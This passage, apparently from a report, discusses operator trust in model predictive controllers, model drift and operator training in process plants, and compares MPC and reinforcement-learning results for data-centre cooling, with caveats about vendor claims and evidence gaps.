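When the controller behaves in a way they can't explain, some operators switch it off, possibly for the rest of the shift. Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at the chemical company Dow, defends this response in Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, because operators are responsible for keeping the plant safe. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the controller's predictions for the process and which limits are restricting it.

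An operator who distrusts the controller can also leave it on but narrow its limits until it has almost no room to act. Suppose the valve in the pressure example is at 50% and is restricted to between 49% and 51%. It can close by only one percentage point, so the pressure stops at 11.3 bar even if the pressure limit has the highest rank. Plant staff who record only how often the controller is switched on will miss this problem. Forbes and colleagues list controller saturation as another common measure, which should reveal valves that are constantly at their limits.

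Models also become less accurate with age. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to changes in raw materials, worn equipment and instruments, and new ways of running the plant. They cite a 2010 survey in which 33% of MPC users in Japan called dealing with declining performance a major problem. Retuning the PID loops can also make a model inaccurate, because its step responses include the loops' behaviour. Replacing the model may require another plant test, and the person responsible may not be an expert.

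A new setpoint can expose the same weakness immediately if the process behaves differently there. On paper machines, engineers deal with this by grouping similar grades of paper. When the operator changes to a grade in another group, the controller loads a different model and tuning. The operator can still change the objective quickly, but only because engineers prepared a model for each group in advance.

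Operators also need skill to move a plant between operating points. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a training system for an air separation plant with four steady operating points. Trainees move the plant between any two of them while the system introduces faults, so they practise recognizing when the MPC controller is performing poorly and dealing with the consequences.

Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer interviewed by Chemical Processing, saw how much it matters that operators understand how the controller will respond. When a belt broke on a cooling fan, one operator realized that the controller would react to the rising temperature by cutting the feed rate. The operator adjusted the controller's model to keep the feed steady during the repair and restored normal operation within 20 minutes. Another operator with a similar failure could say only that the controller had cut the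 feed.

Software may help with explanations. AspenTech, which sells the current version of DMC, has added an assistant that simulates several changes and ranks them by how close they come to the operator's target, such as a feed rate of 25,000 barrels a day. Dow's specialists tested it on a couple of controllers and felt they learned little more from it than from their existing tools. Ashcraft thinks it may be more useful to newer staff, but he worries they could carry out a recommendation without finding out why the plant had changed.

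### Cooling data centres with MPC and reinforcement learning

Data-centre cooling allows a rough comparison between MPC and trained policies on real equipment. Lazic and colleagues used MPC in Google's data centres in 2018. Their controller learned a linear model by making small, safe, random changes, then planned fan speeds and water flows to control temperature and airflow (*Reinforcement Learning Applications*, 2019). *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) puts the cost reduction at 17.9%.

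DeepMind and Google later tested reinforcement learning at two commercial sites with Trane, which supplies building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 deployment by Zhan and colleagues, in which a policy trained on recorded data saved 14–21% of energy in a working data centre.

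These results don't show that either approach is better, because the MPC figure is a reduction in cost, the others are reductions in energy use, and the buildings and the replaced controllers were different. The savings also don't measure how well each controller would respond to a new objective.

The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments. It adds that researchers often report how accurately a model predicts without measuring how much energy the predictions save.

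### Recent plant results

Plant results from 2025 and 2026 have similar gaps. Rockwell Automation (2026) says its MPC system improved the efficiency of a food manufacturer's dryer by as much as 21% and paid for itself in six months. Rockwell is describing its own product, and "as much as 21%" is the best result, not the average.

ExxonMobil has installed the current version of DMC, which can adapt during operation, to optimize production at 100 oil wells. Chemical Processing gives no figure for the benefit, and ExxonMobil's Dylan Pugh warns that rapid changes in AI won't necessarily deliver value.

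*Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) tested MPC on 16 production batches that the initial model hadn't been trained on. The setpoints came from the product's brand standard: 66.5 °C in the furnace, and 18.2% moisture and 58.5 °C at the outlet. The controller ran in advisor mode, calculating valve settings without applying them. The predicted temperatures and moisture stayed closer to the setpoints than the recorded values did, but the controller's own model made those predictions, so confirming the improvement would require a test in which the controller operates the valves.
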